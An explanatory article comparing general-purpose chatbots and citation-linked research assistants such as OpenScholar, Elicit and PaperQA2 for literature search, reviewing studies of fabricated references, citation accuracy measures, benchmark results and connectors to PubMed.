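# Chatbots and citation-linked research assistants for literature search

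## How a chatbot and a research assistant produce a reference

People use both general-purpose chatbots and citation-linked research assistants to find and summarise research. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, converses on any subject. A research assistant, such as Elicit, Consensus, Scite or OpenScholar, answers from a stored collection of papers, its corpus, and links the statements in its answer to papers in that collection. Both run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to continue whatever passage it receives, and both give the user a few paragraphs with references. The references can look identical but may have been produced in quite different ways, and much of the disagreement over whether to trust them comes from that difference.

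A scholarly reference gives a work's authors, title, journal or conference, and year, usually with an identifier such as a DOI (digital object identifier), a string that leads to the publisher's page for that work. A machine can compose a reference or look it up.

### Composing a reference and pointing to one

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, each a likely continuation of the text so far. When it answers from memory, it looks nothing up and writes a reference the way it writes any other sentence, using only patterns from its training text. It follows a surname with a likely initial, then a likely title. The result is often correct for a famous work that appears in thousands of reference lists, but for an obscure work the model still produces something that looks like a reference and may be wrong.

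The resulting references are often partly right and partly wrong. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from April and July 2026 in which models without web search supplied the missing reference for 69 biomedical passages. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. In the wrong lists, the model had typically kept the true first author and made up the rest. Another answer paired the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the number of an orthodontics paper in PubMed, the free US index of biomedical literature. Copying from a catalogue would not produce this error, but a model generates the title and the number because each is a plausible thing to come next, and nothing else ties them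 to the same paper.

The alternative is called retrieval-augmented generation. Software first searches a collection for passages relevant to the question, then adds them to the model's input, and the model writes its answer from them. Each passage comes with a record of its origin, so the reference can be a pointer to that record. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offers software developers a simple version. It splits the developer's documents into sentences, passes them to Claude along with the question, and returns an answer whose citations refer to particular sentences. Because software extracts the cited text, Anthropic's documentation, *Citations*, describes the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. The guarantee covers only where a pointer leads, so a citation can still point to a real passage that has little to do with the sentence citing it.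 A citation may also be missing, and Anthropic advises developers who have Claude fill in a set of fields from a document to check that each field has one.

### One question put to three tools

In August 2024, a group of Massachusetts health sciences librarians asked several free AI tools for peer-reviewed articles on hospital discharge "teach-back," in which patients repeat their instructions in their own words. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) reports what each tool returned.

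ChatGPT gave six librarians 101 references, and no one could find a work matching 82 of them. The paper does not record whether ChatGPT could search the web in those sessions, but the result is about what one would expect of a chatbot answering from memory. Such a chatbot continues the text of the request with a list of articles, without drawing any of the references from a source outside the model.

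Perplexity, a web answer engine that runs a search for each question and returns a written answer with links, gave 164 references, of which three were fabricated. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) describes the design, in which the language model receives the user's question and content retrieved by a search, and writes from both. A chatbot with search works the same way, and answer engines belong in the same class because both draw on the open web rather than a fixed corpus of papers. In these tools, the teach-back request becomes one or more search queries, and the links in the answer come from the pages that the search returns. In the version that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, provides to developers, each citation includes the page's address and title and the positions in the answer where the model drew on it.

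Even with search, a model may take the link from the results and compose the rest of the reference from memory. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model connected to a database can still corrupt bibliographic data as it processes the results. In spring 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with search forced on, for *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026). They gave the models the title and first author of each of 931 papers and asked for a complete bibliographic entry. Only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. Accuracy on individual fields was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for much-cited ones, and Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. Part of the drop may instead occur because search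 engines are slow to index new papers, which is how Rao and Callison-Burch explain the gap between 2025 and 2026 papers.

Some chatbots also have a deep research mode, which runs many searches over several steps and writes a long report. These deep research agents differ from an ordinary chatbot with search mostly in the number of searches they run and links they provide. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) compared several systems in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. Google's agent averaged 113 links per question and OpenAI's averaged 41, while chatbots that searched once averaged 3 to 24.

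OpenEvidence, a medical tool for clinicians, returned 94 references on teach-back, all of them real. Its makers have not revealed how it finds them. Ettien and colleagues suspect that it uses the search functions of medical collections instead of letting the model write the citations, which would make it a research assistant in the sense used here. OpenScholar's workings are public. Asai, He and colleagues (2024, *OpenScholar*) built it on 45 million open-access papers, which software split into passages of 250 words. Given the teach-back question, OpenScholar would select the passages that match best, and the model would write an answer with markers linked to them. Each reference would then come from the corpus's own record of the paper. A research assistant cannot cite a paper it cannot retrieve. OpenScholar reduces this limitation by adding abstracts from Semantic Scholar, a large scholarly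 index, and results from a web search restricted to academic sites. This makes the distinction between a research assistant and a chatbot with search less sharp than the names suggest.

### Why the product name does not settle it

The same chatbot can answer from memory in one conversation and from search results in the next. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT may search the web automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also turn search on themselves or have ChatGPT redo an answer with web results. OpenAI also says that features that need web search, including deep research, may be unavailable in some workplace accounts. Two colleagues could therefore ask ChatGPT the teach-back question on the same afternoon, and one could get references from memory while the other gets them from a web search.

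For *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) questioned GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 on 10 March 2026 through their ordinary paid web pages. They switched browsing off, so all three products answered from memory even though they can search. The choice of mode also matters. *Trust, truth and transparency* compared nine chatbots on surgical questions and found that ChatGPT-5 gave references only when the prompt requested them, while ChatGPT-5 Think, the same product in another mode, always gave them. A reader who does not know the settings behind an answer can at least look for links. OpenAI describes citations that open their source as a feature of answers that used search, so it seems prudent to treat a list of references without links as the product of memory.

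### What to ask about a citation

Five questions apply to a citation from any tool: does the work exist, are its details right, does it support the claim, is it sound, and did the tool leave out better papers? A good answer to one question is little evidence of a good answer to the next.

A fabricated reference cites a work that does not exist. A web link that fails to open is not necessarily fabricated, because real pages disappear. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch therefore call a dead link stale if the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, has a copy of the page. If there is no archived copy, they treat the link as one that probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so this method will misclassify a few real pages. They compared ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than 2025, and found that between 3% and 13% of links, depending on the system, neither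 opened nor had an archived copy.

A reference can point to a real paper but get its details wrong, as with the invented co-authors above. Even when the details are correct, the paper may not support the sentence that cites it. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a test based on orthopaedic guidelines, found every bibliographic detail right in 49.34% of citations. The paper describes this as an upper bound on reliability, because the test did not check whether the cited papers were relevant to the recommendations they accompanied.

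In a small trial in March 2024, the library of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) asked four research assistants, Scite, Elicit, Consensus and Scopus AI, "does sleeping less lead to weight gain?" HKUST Library's *Trust in AI* reports that all the citations were real and most matched the text, but in places a tool had drawn its conclusion from the introductory remarks in an abstract instead of the study's findings. Scite cited a case study from a possibly predatory journal, meaning one that charges authors fees and does little or no reviewing, and Elicit and Consensus both cited a brief note summarising somebody else's article. Only Elicit and Scopus AI cited a study with contrary evidence, and readers of the other two answers had no way to notice that it was missing.

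The four tools also found largely different papers. Different corpora would explain at least some of this. The library was surprised at first because it believed that Scite, Elicit and Consensus all drew on Semantic Scholar, but it later corrected itself, saying that Scite uses only open-access papers and material from its own agreements with publishers.

### The measures

Liu and colleagues defined two measures of whether an answer engine's citations support its text. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a source that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Suppose an answer makes ten statements that need a source and has twelve citations. Nine of the citations support their statements, and together they fully support six of the ten. The other three citations are each attached to a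 different statement that they don't support, and the last statement has no citation. Recall is 6/10, or 0.60, and precision is 9/12, or 0.75.

Either figure alone is easy to inflate. An engine that attached every page on the internet to every statement would score high on recall, as Liu and colleagues remark, and very low on precision. Conversely, an answer with one perfect citation and nine bare statements has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.10. F1 combines the two in a way that punishes imbalance, as twice their product divided by their sum:

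F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.90 / 1.35 = 0.67

For the lopsided answer F1 is 0.18, whereas a simple average would have given it a flattering 0.55.

The definitions leave some room for judgement. Liu and colleagues count a citation that supports only half of a statement towards precision if another citation supports the other half and neither suffices alone. Asai and colleagues also ask whether a citation is necessary, which is a stricter test. Precision scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

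Search recall, a separate concept despite its name, is the share of all relevant papers that a search finds. If forty papers are relevant to teach-back at discharge and a tool lists ten of them, its search recall is 0.25, even if all ten are real and every sentence about them is accurate. The total number of relevant papers is usually unknown, so researchers substitute a list that experts have drawn up beforehand. For example, *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* measures how far each tool's results overlap with key references chosen by cardiologists.

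The fabrication rate is the share of a tool's references that are fabricated, and it depends on whether repeated references are counted. Ettien and colleagues calculated it both ways, over every reference that a tool gave to any librarian and over unique references only. Their figures cover the teach-back question and a later one on diets for patients at risk of infection.

| Tool, August–September 2024 | Fabricated, all references | Fabricated, unique references |
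|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 125 of 177 (70.6%) | 125 of 154 (81.2%) |
| Gemini | 97 of 153 (63.4%) | 63 of 88 (71.6%) |
| Copilot | 84 of 202 (41.6%) | 72 of 99 (72.7%) |
| Claude | 37 of 138 (26.8%) | 31 of 78 (39.7%) |
| Perplexity | 10 of 334 (3.0%) | 3 of 46 (6.5%) |

Every fabrication rate rises when duplicates are removed, because real papers come up repeatedly while an invented one usually appears once. ChatGPT's 52 real references were only 29 different papers, while its 125 fabrications were all different. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found the same pattern among ten models answering from memory. Titles that only one model produced matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that three or more produced. The rate over all references is the relevant one for someone who asks once and uses the list as given, while someone who merges the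 lists from many attempts will end up closer to the rate without duplicates.

The fabrication rate also depends on whether responses without a reference are counted. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 fabricated a reference in 10.2% of its responses, the lowest rate of the 26 models. But it gave no reference in 52.1% of its responses, and it fabricated a reference in 21.3% of the rest.

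The reported error rate depends on how wrong a reference must be before it counts. Seifi and Seyfi checked 300 references and found that 55.0% contained some error and 28.3% corresponded to no publication. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to a database record and counted anything below 80 as hallucinated, which gave GPT-4o-mini a rate of 45.3%. With the cut-off at 65, the rate was 16.7%. The lower figure is probably closer to the rate of outright fabrication, because a check of 75 references that scored between the two cut-offs found 71 to be genuine works, though a language model with web search did the checking.

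People who compare these tools tend to hold one of three views about which to rely on. Some favour research assistants built on scholarly databases, because citations that link to a collection of real papers leave the model little room to invent references. Others favour general-purpose chatbots that search, because they think a stronger model with access to the open web can find and read papers as well or better. A third group would keep ordinary database searches central and use AI tools in support, especially in systematic reviews, which try to find every relevant study through a search that others can repeat.

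## The case for research assistants built on scholarly databases

People who favour research assistants argue that a tool cannot invent a reference if it can cite only papers that its software has fetched from a stored collection. A link to the paper, or better still to the passage a sentence is based on, also lets the reader check the sentence against its source. When a chatbot writes a reference from memory, the reader must first find out whether the work exists.

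The makers of these tools make a similar case. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which built OpenScholar with the University of Washington, writes in *Now in Nature* (2026) that general-purpose systems can produce a plausible summary but often cite irrelevant work, or make up sources, when a user asks for evidence. Elicit tells its users that it takes information directly from papers or generates it from them, and then highlights the source text. A report by IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services, quotes similar promises from Scite and from Consensus, whose help pages say that all its citations are real papers.

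These promises are about whether the cited references exist, and librarians' small trials support them. None of the four assistants that HKUST Library tried invented a reference, and neither did OpenEvidence.

### How OpenScholar builds an answer

OpenScholar is the easiest assistant to examine because its makers published the code, the model and the collection. The question about hospital discharge and teach-back can illustrate the sequence of steps that Asai and colleagues describe.

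Before users asked any questions, the OpenScholar team attached the source paper's title to each of the 234 million 250-word passages from its 45 million papers. A small model called the retriever then converted every passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

The retriever turns the question into an embedding too, and software picks the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to it. This search can find a passage about patients repeating their instructions even if the passage never uses the word "teach-back." The searches of Semantic Scholar and academic sites run at the same time. For Semantic Scholar, the language model writes keywords, and the software fetches matching papers in order of citation count. Together the searches produce between 100 and 1,000 passages, many of them useless.

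A second model, the reranker, then narrows this pool. The retriever is fast because it compares embeddings made separately for the question and each passage, so it never processes the two together. The reranker does this for every candidate and gives each a relevance score. The software adds some weight for a paper's citation count, keeps at most three passages from any one paper, and passes the top ten to the language model that writes the answer. When the team gave more than ten passages to an off-the-shelf Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, both the correctness of its answers and the accuracy of its citations fell.

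The model now writes a draft with citation markers, then writes up to three comments on it, for example that the answer covers only one group of patients. If a comment identifies missing content, the model also writes a new search query, and the software fetches more passages. The model revises the draft one comment at a time. Finally, it checks the text for claims that need a source and, where a proper citation is missing, adds one to a retrieved passage.

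Only the search and ranking steps use stored records. A language model decides which citation goes with which sentence, and the same model checks those matches at the end, so real papers can still be cited for the wrong sentences.

The team used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B for the writing, and also trained its own model, OpenScholar-8B, from the small Llama. ("8B" stands for eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training.) Much of the training data came from running the whole chain with the 70B model and keeping the better answers, so that the small model would learn to write in one pass something close to what the large one wrote after revision.

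Ai2 has since developed OpenScholar into other tools. The first was Scholar QA, which now writes the literature reports in Asta, an assistant that Ai2 launched in August 2025. Asta covers 23 fields and updates weekly, according to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026). Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Ai2 Scholar QA* that Scholar QA searches over 100 million abstracts and the full text of 11.7 million papers. The model first copies out the exact quotes relevant to the question and sorts them under headings, then writes each part of the report from the quotes assigned to it. Clicking a citation opens a card with the paper's title and authors and, in many cases, the excerpt that the model used.

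Scholar QA also lets the model write from memory where retrieved quotes are lacking, an exception to the rule that everything comes from the collection. Singh and colleagues allowed this because an early version, which wrote only from quotes, discussed whatever the quotes contained and failed to answer the question when the search found little relevant material. More than 30% of the test questions also needed background beyond what was asked. They instructed the model to cite text written from memory as "LLM Memory". The label warns readers, but only if the model applies it, and a section with no quotes comes entirely from memory.

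### What Elicit, Consensus, Scite and OpenEvidence search

Of the four, Elicit describes its collection most fully. It searches about 138 million papers from Semantic Scholar, PubMed and OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, and updates the collection weekly. The collection includes preprints (papers posted before peer review) but no books or dissertations, and Elicit warns of gaps in Chinese publications and in reports published outside journals. Users can also search the US register of clinical trials.

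As evidence of its coverage, Elicit cites an April 2025 study of 1,249 papers from international clinical guidelines. OpenAlex contained 98.6% of them and Semantic Scholar 98.3%, compared with 96.8% for Embase, a subscription database of biomedical research, and 93.0% for PubMed. These figures measure how many of the papers each database contains, not how many Elicit's search would find.

Elicit can read the full text only if a paper is open access, or if the user has a subscription to the journal and installs Elicit's browser extension. Otherwise it uses the title and abstract. This weakens the second half of the case for research assistants, because a link to an abstract does not take the reader to the passage in the paper needed to check a claim.

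Colorado School of Mines' *Analyze research papers at superhuman speed* reproduces an older text from Elicit, written when its collection held 125 million papers. In it, Elicit tells users to assume, as a rule of thumb, that around 90% of the information they see is accurate, and to check the work closely. This is Elicit's own estimate, and the guide mentions no test behind it. On its limitations page, Elicit adds that the tool may miss a paper's nuance or misunderstand what a source refers to. Elicit would rather the tool give no answer than a wrong one.

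Consensus searches Semantic Scholar's collection and summarises findings from the papers it retrieves, according to the *Semantic Scholar* page on the University of British Columbia's wiki. Its collection therefore overlaps heavily with Elicit's, and a paper missing from Semantic Scholar may be missing from both.

Scite started from a different idea, sorting citations by whether the citing paper supports or disputes the cited one. Its chatbot, Scite Assistant, writes summaries with references, and HKUST Library liked that hovering over a citation shows the extract that is supposed to support the statement. None of the four tools comes closer to the benefit claimed for them, because readers can compare a sentence with its evidence without leaving the page. However, Scite's collection is limited to open-access papers and those it has licensed.

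OpenEvidence is the hardest to assess in this respect because its search method is secret. A clinician can open the papers it cites but cannot tell which papers it left out.

### PaperQA2 and human readers

PaperQA2 is a research assistant that works with the full text of papers. It was developed by FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, and *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. OpenScholar follows a fixed order of steps, whereas in PaperQA2 a language model chooses which tool to use next and can return to an earlier one. It can search for papers by keyword, gather evidence from them, follow their citations to related papers, or write the answer. If a search finds little, the model can change the keywords and try again. A version of PaperQA2 with a fixed order of steps answered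 fewer questions correctly.

PaperQA2 gathers evidence by ranking the passages and taking the top thirty. A language model then summarises each one in relation to the question and scores its relevance. The model that writes the answer receives these summaries, not the passages. This lets PaperQA2 consider far more text for each question, and removing the step lowered accuracy considerably. The step also adds more machine-written text between the paper and the sentence that cites it.

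Skarlinski and colleagues tested PaperQA2 on LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions they wrote about recent biology papers. The answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. Nine people who had, or were studying for, doctorates in biology or a related science also answered subsets of the questions. They had about a week, could use any online tool, and were offered $3 to $12 per question as an incentive. PaperQA2 was right on 85.2% of the questions it answered, compared with 73.8% for the human participants. Over all the questions, including unanswered ones, PaperQA2 scored 66.0% and the participants 67.7%, which was not a significant difference. PaperQA2 left about a fifth of the questions unanswered, so its advantage came from declining to answer when the evidence was insufficient, not from finding more answers.

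A second test is closer to ordinary use. The team had PaperQA2 write 240 encyclopaedia-style articles about human genes and gave experts 375 statements, some from these articles and some from the matching Wikipedia entries, without saying which were which. PaperQA2 did better than Wikipedia, but 13.5% of its statements still had a citation that did not support them, compared with 24.9% in Wikipedia, and 3.5% had no citation, compared with 13.6%. Of the 23 unsupported statements from PaperQA2, 12 contained an error of reasoning and 10 were probably true but cited the wrong source.

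The same paper gives a reason not to treat research assistants as a single class. In its LitQA2 comparison, every tool that searched for sources except Elicit did better than the chatbots answering from memory. A likely reason for Elicit's result is that LitQA2 questions cannot be answered from abstracts.

### What ScholarQABench found

The main evidence for OpenScholar comes from ScholarQABench, a benchmark that Asai and colleagues built alongside it. It has 2,967 questions that take several papers to answer, written by experts who had doctorates or were in doctoral training. Of these, 1,451 are on biomedicine and 1,308 on neuroscience. These have no model answers, so they can test only citations. Another 100 are on computer science, and for each, two experts listed the points that a good answer should contain. The last 108 cover computer science, physics and biomedicine, and have full answers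 written by experts, who spent an average of 56 minutes on each. The benchmark also includes three older sets of questions that a single paper can answer.

The two main measures are correctness and citation F1. A language model marks correctness on the computer science questions, basing 60% of the score on the experts' points and 40% on general qualities such as length, citations and excerpts. For citation F1, the team used its stricter test of precision.

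Nature published the OpenScholar paper in February 2026. According to the journal's release, Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), GPT-4o fabricated citations in 78 to 90% of cases, while OpenScholar's citation accuracy was similar to that of human experts. The release gives OpenScholar's lead in correctness as 6.1% over GPT-4o and 5.5% over PaperQA2, whereas the summary of the November 2024 preprint gave 5% and 7%. The newer figures match the gaps in the preprint's results on 100 computer science questions, where OpenScholar-8B scored 51.1 out of 100, GPT-4o 45.0 and PaperQA2 45.6. The newer figures are therefore best read as points on that scale, and they rest on 100 questions in one field.

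The gap in fabricated references is far larger. In the preprint, GPT-4o cited an average of 5.74 papers per computer science answer, of which 4.52 did not exist. In biomedicine, 4.97 of 5.24 did not exist, or 94.8%, which is above the range in the headline. OpenScholar-8B cited an average of 9.65 papers per answer in computer science and 6.25 in biomedicine, and all of them existed.

Sixteen experts then compared the models' answers to the 108 questions with answers written by other experts. They preferred the answer from OpenScholar-8B 51% of the time, from OpenScholar with GPT-4o 70% of the time, and from GPT-4o alone about 32% of the time.

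OpenScholar may have benefited from giving longer answers than the humans. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026) reports that OpenScholar's two versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words per answer, against 424 for the humans. To test the effect of length, the team had GPT-4o shorten 50 of the answers to roughly 330 words. Experts still preferred the shortened answer, or called it a tie, in 75% of cases, close to the 77% for full-length answers.

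A more serious doubt is whether the experts were judging citations. They spent about five minutes on each comparison. The team read 59 of their written explanations and found that 29% mentioned coverage and only 9% mentioned citations, in some cases because the expert thought the cited papers were outdated or less representative than others in the field. Asai and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have focused more on the quality of the writing than on factual or citation accuracy. The preferences are good evidence that OpenScholar's answers were fuller than what an expert writes in an hour, but they provide little evidence about whether its references are reliable.

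### Where the gain came from

The GPT-4o in these comparisons had no search. Asai and colleagues asked a May 2024 version to answer and list the titles of its sources, then checked whether the titles existed. If a paper was real, they used only its abstract to judge whether it supported the statement, so a claim supported only in the full text could count against the model. The 78 to 90% measures a chatbot answering from memory. It shows the value of looking papers up, which a chatbot with search also does.

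The preprint includes an intermediate case in which the team gave each model the question and passages from the OpenScholar collection, but left out the reranking, self-criticism and citation check. The results for the 100 computer science questions are below, with correctness first and citation F1 second, both out of 100.

| Writing model | From memory | Plain retrieval | Full OpenScholar |
|---|---|---|---|
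| Llama 3.1 8B (OpenScholar-8B in the last column) | 41.9 / 0.0 | 46.7 / 26.1 | 51.1 / 47.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.9 / 0.0 | 48.5 / 24.5 | 52.5 / 45.9 |
| GPT-4o | 45.0 / 0.1 | 52.4 / 31.1 | 57.7 / 39.5 |

Plain retrieval accounts for roughly half of the gain in correctness for all three models. It also accounts for a little over half of the gain in citation F1 for the two Llama models and nearly four fifths for GPT-4o. This partly supports the case for research assistants, because the passages came from a scholarly collection. But no model in the experiment retrieved from the open web, so it is unclear whether the gains depended on using a scholarly collection.

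The extra steps contributed, though unequally. Without the reranker, citation F1 fell from 47.9 to 28.2 for OpenScholar-8B and from 39.5 to 22.9 for the GPT-4o version, the largest drop from removing any one step. Without the final citation check, it fell by 3.9 and 8.9 points respectively. Removing the self-criticism lowered the GPT-4o version's score by 8.5 points, but OpenScholar-8B scored slightly higher without it, at 50.2. Choosing which passages to show the model seems to have mattered more than anything the model did afterwards.

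PaperQA2 is a stronger competitor than GPT-4o because, like OpenScholar, it looks up its sources. Its citation F1 on the computer science questions was 48.0, against 47.9 for OpenScholar-8B, and no system in the preprint scored higher on those questions. PaperQA2 led OpenScholar-8B by 56.7 to 50.8 on biomedicine, and OpenScholar-8B led by less than a point on neuroscience. OpenScholar did better on correctness and cost about a third of a cent per question, compared with $0.30 to $2.30 for PaperQA2. The comparison was somewhat unfair to PaperQA2 because its developers had not released their collection of papers. Asai and colleagues instead supplied it with papers suggested by their own retrieval and Semantic Scholar, and they had no access to papers behind paywalls.

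A citation F1 of 48 is modest for tools whose selling point is their citations. If precision and recall were equal, a little under half of the citations would help support their statements, and a little under half of the statements would have full support. Actual support is probably better, because the measure scores each sentence separately, and Asai and colleagues found that a sentence without a citation is often supported by the citation in the next one. If human experts score about the same, as the Nature version reports, then part of the shortfall must come from the strictness of the measure. Even so, the citations are much less reliable than a page full of working links suggests.

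The scores also depend on who does the marking. In 2025, Singh and colleagues put the same 100 questions to several systems and treated every sentence as a claim that needs a citation. The GPT-4o version of OpenScholar scored 25.9 for citations and PaperQA2 scored 25.3, both far below their scores in the preprint. Perplexity's deep research agent, which searches the web, scored 25.2. Scholar QA, the researchers' own tool, scored 48.1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the points that experts wanted to see, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 61.5 answering from memory and 58.0 inside Scholar QA, so looking up papers gave readers something to check but did not make the answers more complete.

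### Newer systems on newer benchmarks

In *OpenScholar Synthesizes Scientific Literature and Reduces Hallucitations*, Stephen Turner (2026), a data scientist at the University of Virginia, points out that the systems OpenScholar was compared with in the Nature paper were already obsolete when the paper appeared. He notes that the comparison did not include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or current deep research agents, and he leaves open whether a specialised tool keeps its edge over the models of 2026.

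Two benchmarks from 2025 had already shown that OpenScholar-8B trails other systems. *ResearchQA* (2025) collected questions from survey articles in 75 fields and had systems write 250-word answers with citations. OpenScholar-8B scored 58.7, behind deep research agents from OpenAI (72.7) and Perplexity (75.3). These agents run on much larger models, so the result mainly shows that a scholarly collection does not make up for a small model.

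The other benchmark is more favourable to research assistants as a group. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of systems on 100 computer science questions from OpenScholar's users. A language model marked each answer for citation precision, citation recall, relevance and coverage, and the four marks were averaged. Asta's Scholar QA scored 87.7, Elicit 85.5 and SciSpace, another commercial assistant, 84.6. OpenAI's deep research agent scored 79.4 and OpenScholar-8B 58.0. The three leading tools owed their advantage to their citation scores, as the case for research assistants would predict.

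There are reasons for some caution about this ranking. Ai2 makes both the benchmark and the tool at the top of it. A statement or citation without a supporting quote can earn at most half marks, which favours tools that display their passages. This is reasonable, but it rewards presentation as well as accuracy. Some tools don't display passages. For *DR Tulu* (2025), Ai2's later work on deep research, the researchers had to download the linked web pages before they could mark GPT-5 and OpenAI's agent, because the two gave only addresses. The citation scores also do not check that the cited papers exist or that the quotes appear in them. The benchmark therefore assumes that citations and quotes are genuine, which is where the argument for research assistants starts.

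Bragg and colleagues then had experts rank answers from six of the systems to see whether they agreed with the automatic scores. Agreement was moderate, at 0.47 on a scale where 1 is an identical ranking. It rose to 0.80 when they left out Elicit, whose answers the experts consistently liked less than the scores implied. An assistant can evidently score well on citation measures and still give answers that specialists do not want.

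Invented references may no longer separate chatbots from specialised research assistants. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that, during development of its benchmark, deep research systems strayed off topic more often than they made things up. The specialised tools' remaining advantage is in how they handle the papers they find, and AstaBench allows a fairly clean estimate of its size. GPT-5 scored 79.8 in a simple general-purpose loop that let it call search tools over Ai2's scholarly collection, and 85.9 inside Scholar QA, which used the same collection.

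## The case for general-purpose chatbots that search

People who favour general-purpose chatbots can fairly ask how much Scholar QA's specialised design is worth if it gains GPT-5 only about six points over a simple loop. The invented papers in the OpenScholar tests came from a chatbot answering from memory. A chatbot that searches the web, reads what it finds and searches again does much the same work as a research assistant, often with a stronger model. It can also use policy papers, technical documents and other material missing from collections of journal articles. On this view, the contrast between the two kinds of tool is a few years out of date.

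Arthur Weiss (2026) takes roughly this position in *AI Deep Research and Why the Old School Has Closed*. Weiss writes that complex research with Google, Google Scholar and PubMed could take days, and that the deep research modes of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and similar products often do it in a fraction of the time. Weiss says researchers still need their old skills, but now use them more to interpret and validate information than to find it.

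Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, complains in *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me* that most academic deep research tools of the time, including Asta Paper Finder, ran fixed internal workflows and did poorly on requests that did not fit those workflows. A general-purpose model can change its approach as it goes, as PaperQA2 does.

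### From one search to many

OpenAI recommends ChatGPT's ordinary search for quick facts and its deep research mode for questions that need many sources. To start a deep research task, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user describes the result they want, and ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions. ChatGPT then proposes a research plan, which the user can edit. While the research runs, the user can follow its progress, interrupt to change the focus, or change which sources ChatGPT may use. The finished report comes with a list of sources and a history of the steps taken. Someone asking about teach-back could delete a planned section on outpatient clinics, or see from the history that nearly all the searches concerned patients with heart failure.

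By default, ChatGPT's deep research uses the public web and any files that the user uploads. The user can also have it search only particular websites, or favour them while still searching elsewhere. Naming PubMed's site would give the chatbot something like a corpus. OpenAI's training page *Deep research* advises users to check the key claims and citations in the finished report.

Tay, in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, credits the improvement in these tools mainly to repeated searching and much less to the final report. In a repeated search, the software looks for papers by keyword and by meaning, has a language model judge which results are relevant, follows the citations in the good ones, and searches again. If a paper on teach-back uses another name for the practice, the next query can include that name. Tay reports that this method consistently has better recall and precision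 than a single embedding search. The comparison concerned academic tools, but the principle also applies to a chatbot that runs many searches.

Ordinary chatbot search has also become more selective. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about these products, reports that ChatGPT now makes heavy use of the "site:" operator, which limits a web search to a single site. The finding comes from Promptwatch, a company that tracks chatbots' answers for clients who want to appear in them.

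### Connecting a chatbot to PubMed

A chatbot can also query a scholarly database directly, through a connector. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic created in late 2024 and that OpenAI and Google now support. Tay (2026), in *What If Claude or ChatGPT Could Search Academic Databases For You*, compares it to USB-C. A database provider builds one program, called an MCP server, that any chatbot following the standard can use. The server offers tools that each handle one kind of request. The model picks a tool and fills in the request, the server returns records, and the model can use them in its next request.

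In October 2025, Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences* announced connectors to PubMed and Wiley's Scholar Gateway. Anthropic's *PubMed* lists the seven tools that the PubMed connector had by December 2026. They let Claude search for articles, fetch abstracts and bibliographic details, find related articles, look up an article from its citation, convert between article identifiers, check copyright status, and fetch full text. Full text is available only for articles in PubMed Central, the free archive that accompanies PubMed.

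For the teach-back question, Claude might search for "teach-back" with "hospital discharge," fetch the abstracts of the most promising results, look for articles related to the best one, and read the full text of any that PubMed Central holds. A user could also paste in a reference list from another chatbot and ask Claude to look up each item. This could catch a reference that pairs one paper's title with another's PubMed number, as in the example from Topaz and colleagues. Scripps AI Enablement's *Anthropic PubMed Connector* also suggests using Claude to refine a conventional PubMed search with Medical Subject Headings, the fixed vocabulary that indexers use to label articles by topic.

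PubMed is one of several scholarly collections that chatbots could reach in this way in 2026.

| Collection | What the chatbot can get from it | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| PubMed | Abstracts, related articles, full text from PubMed Central | Claude; Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
| Consensus | Search results, 20 papers at a time | Claude, ChatGPT |
| Scite | Papers, with counts of supporting and contrasting citations | Claude, ChatGPT |
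| Scholar Gateway | Passages from over 3 million peer-reviewed articles | Claude |
| OpenAlex | Records of over 250 million papers | Claude |

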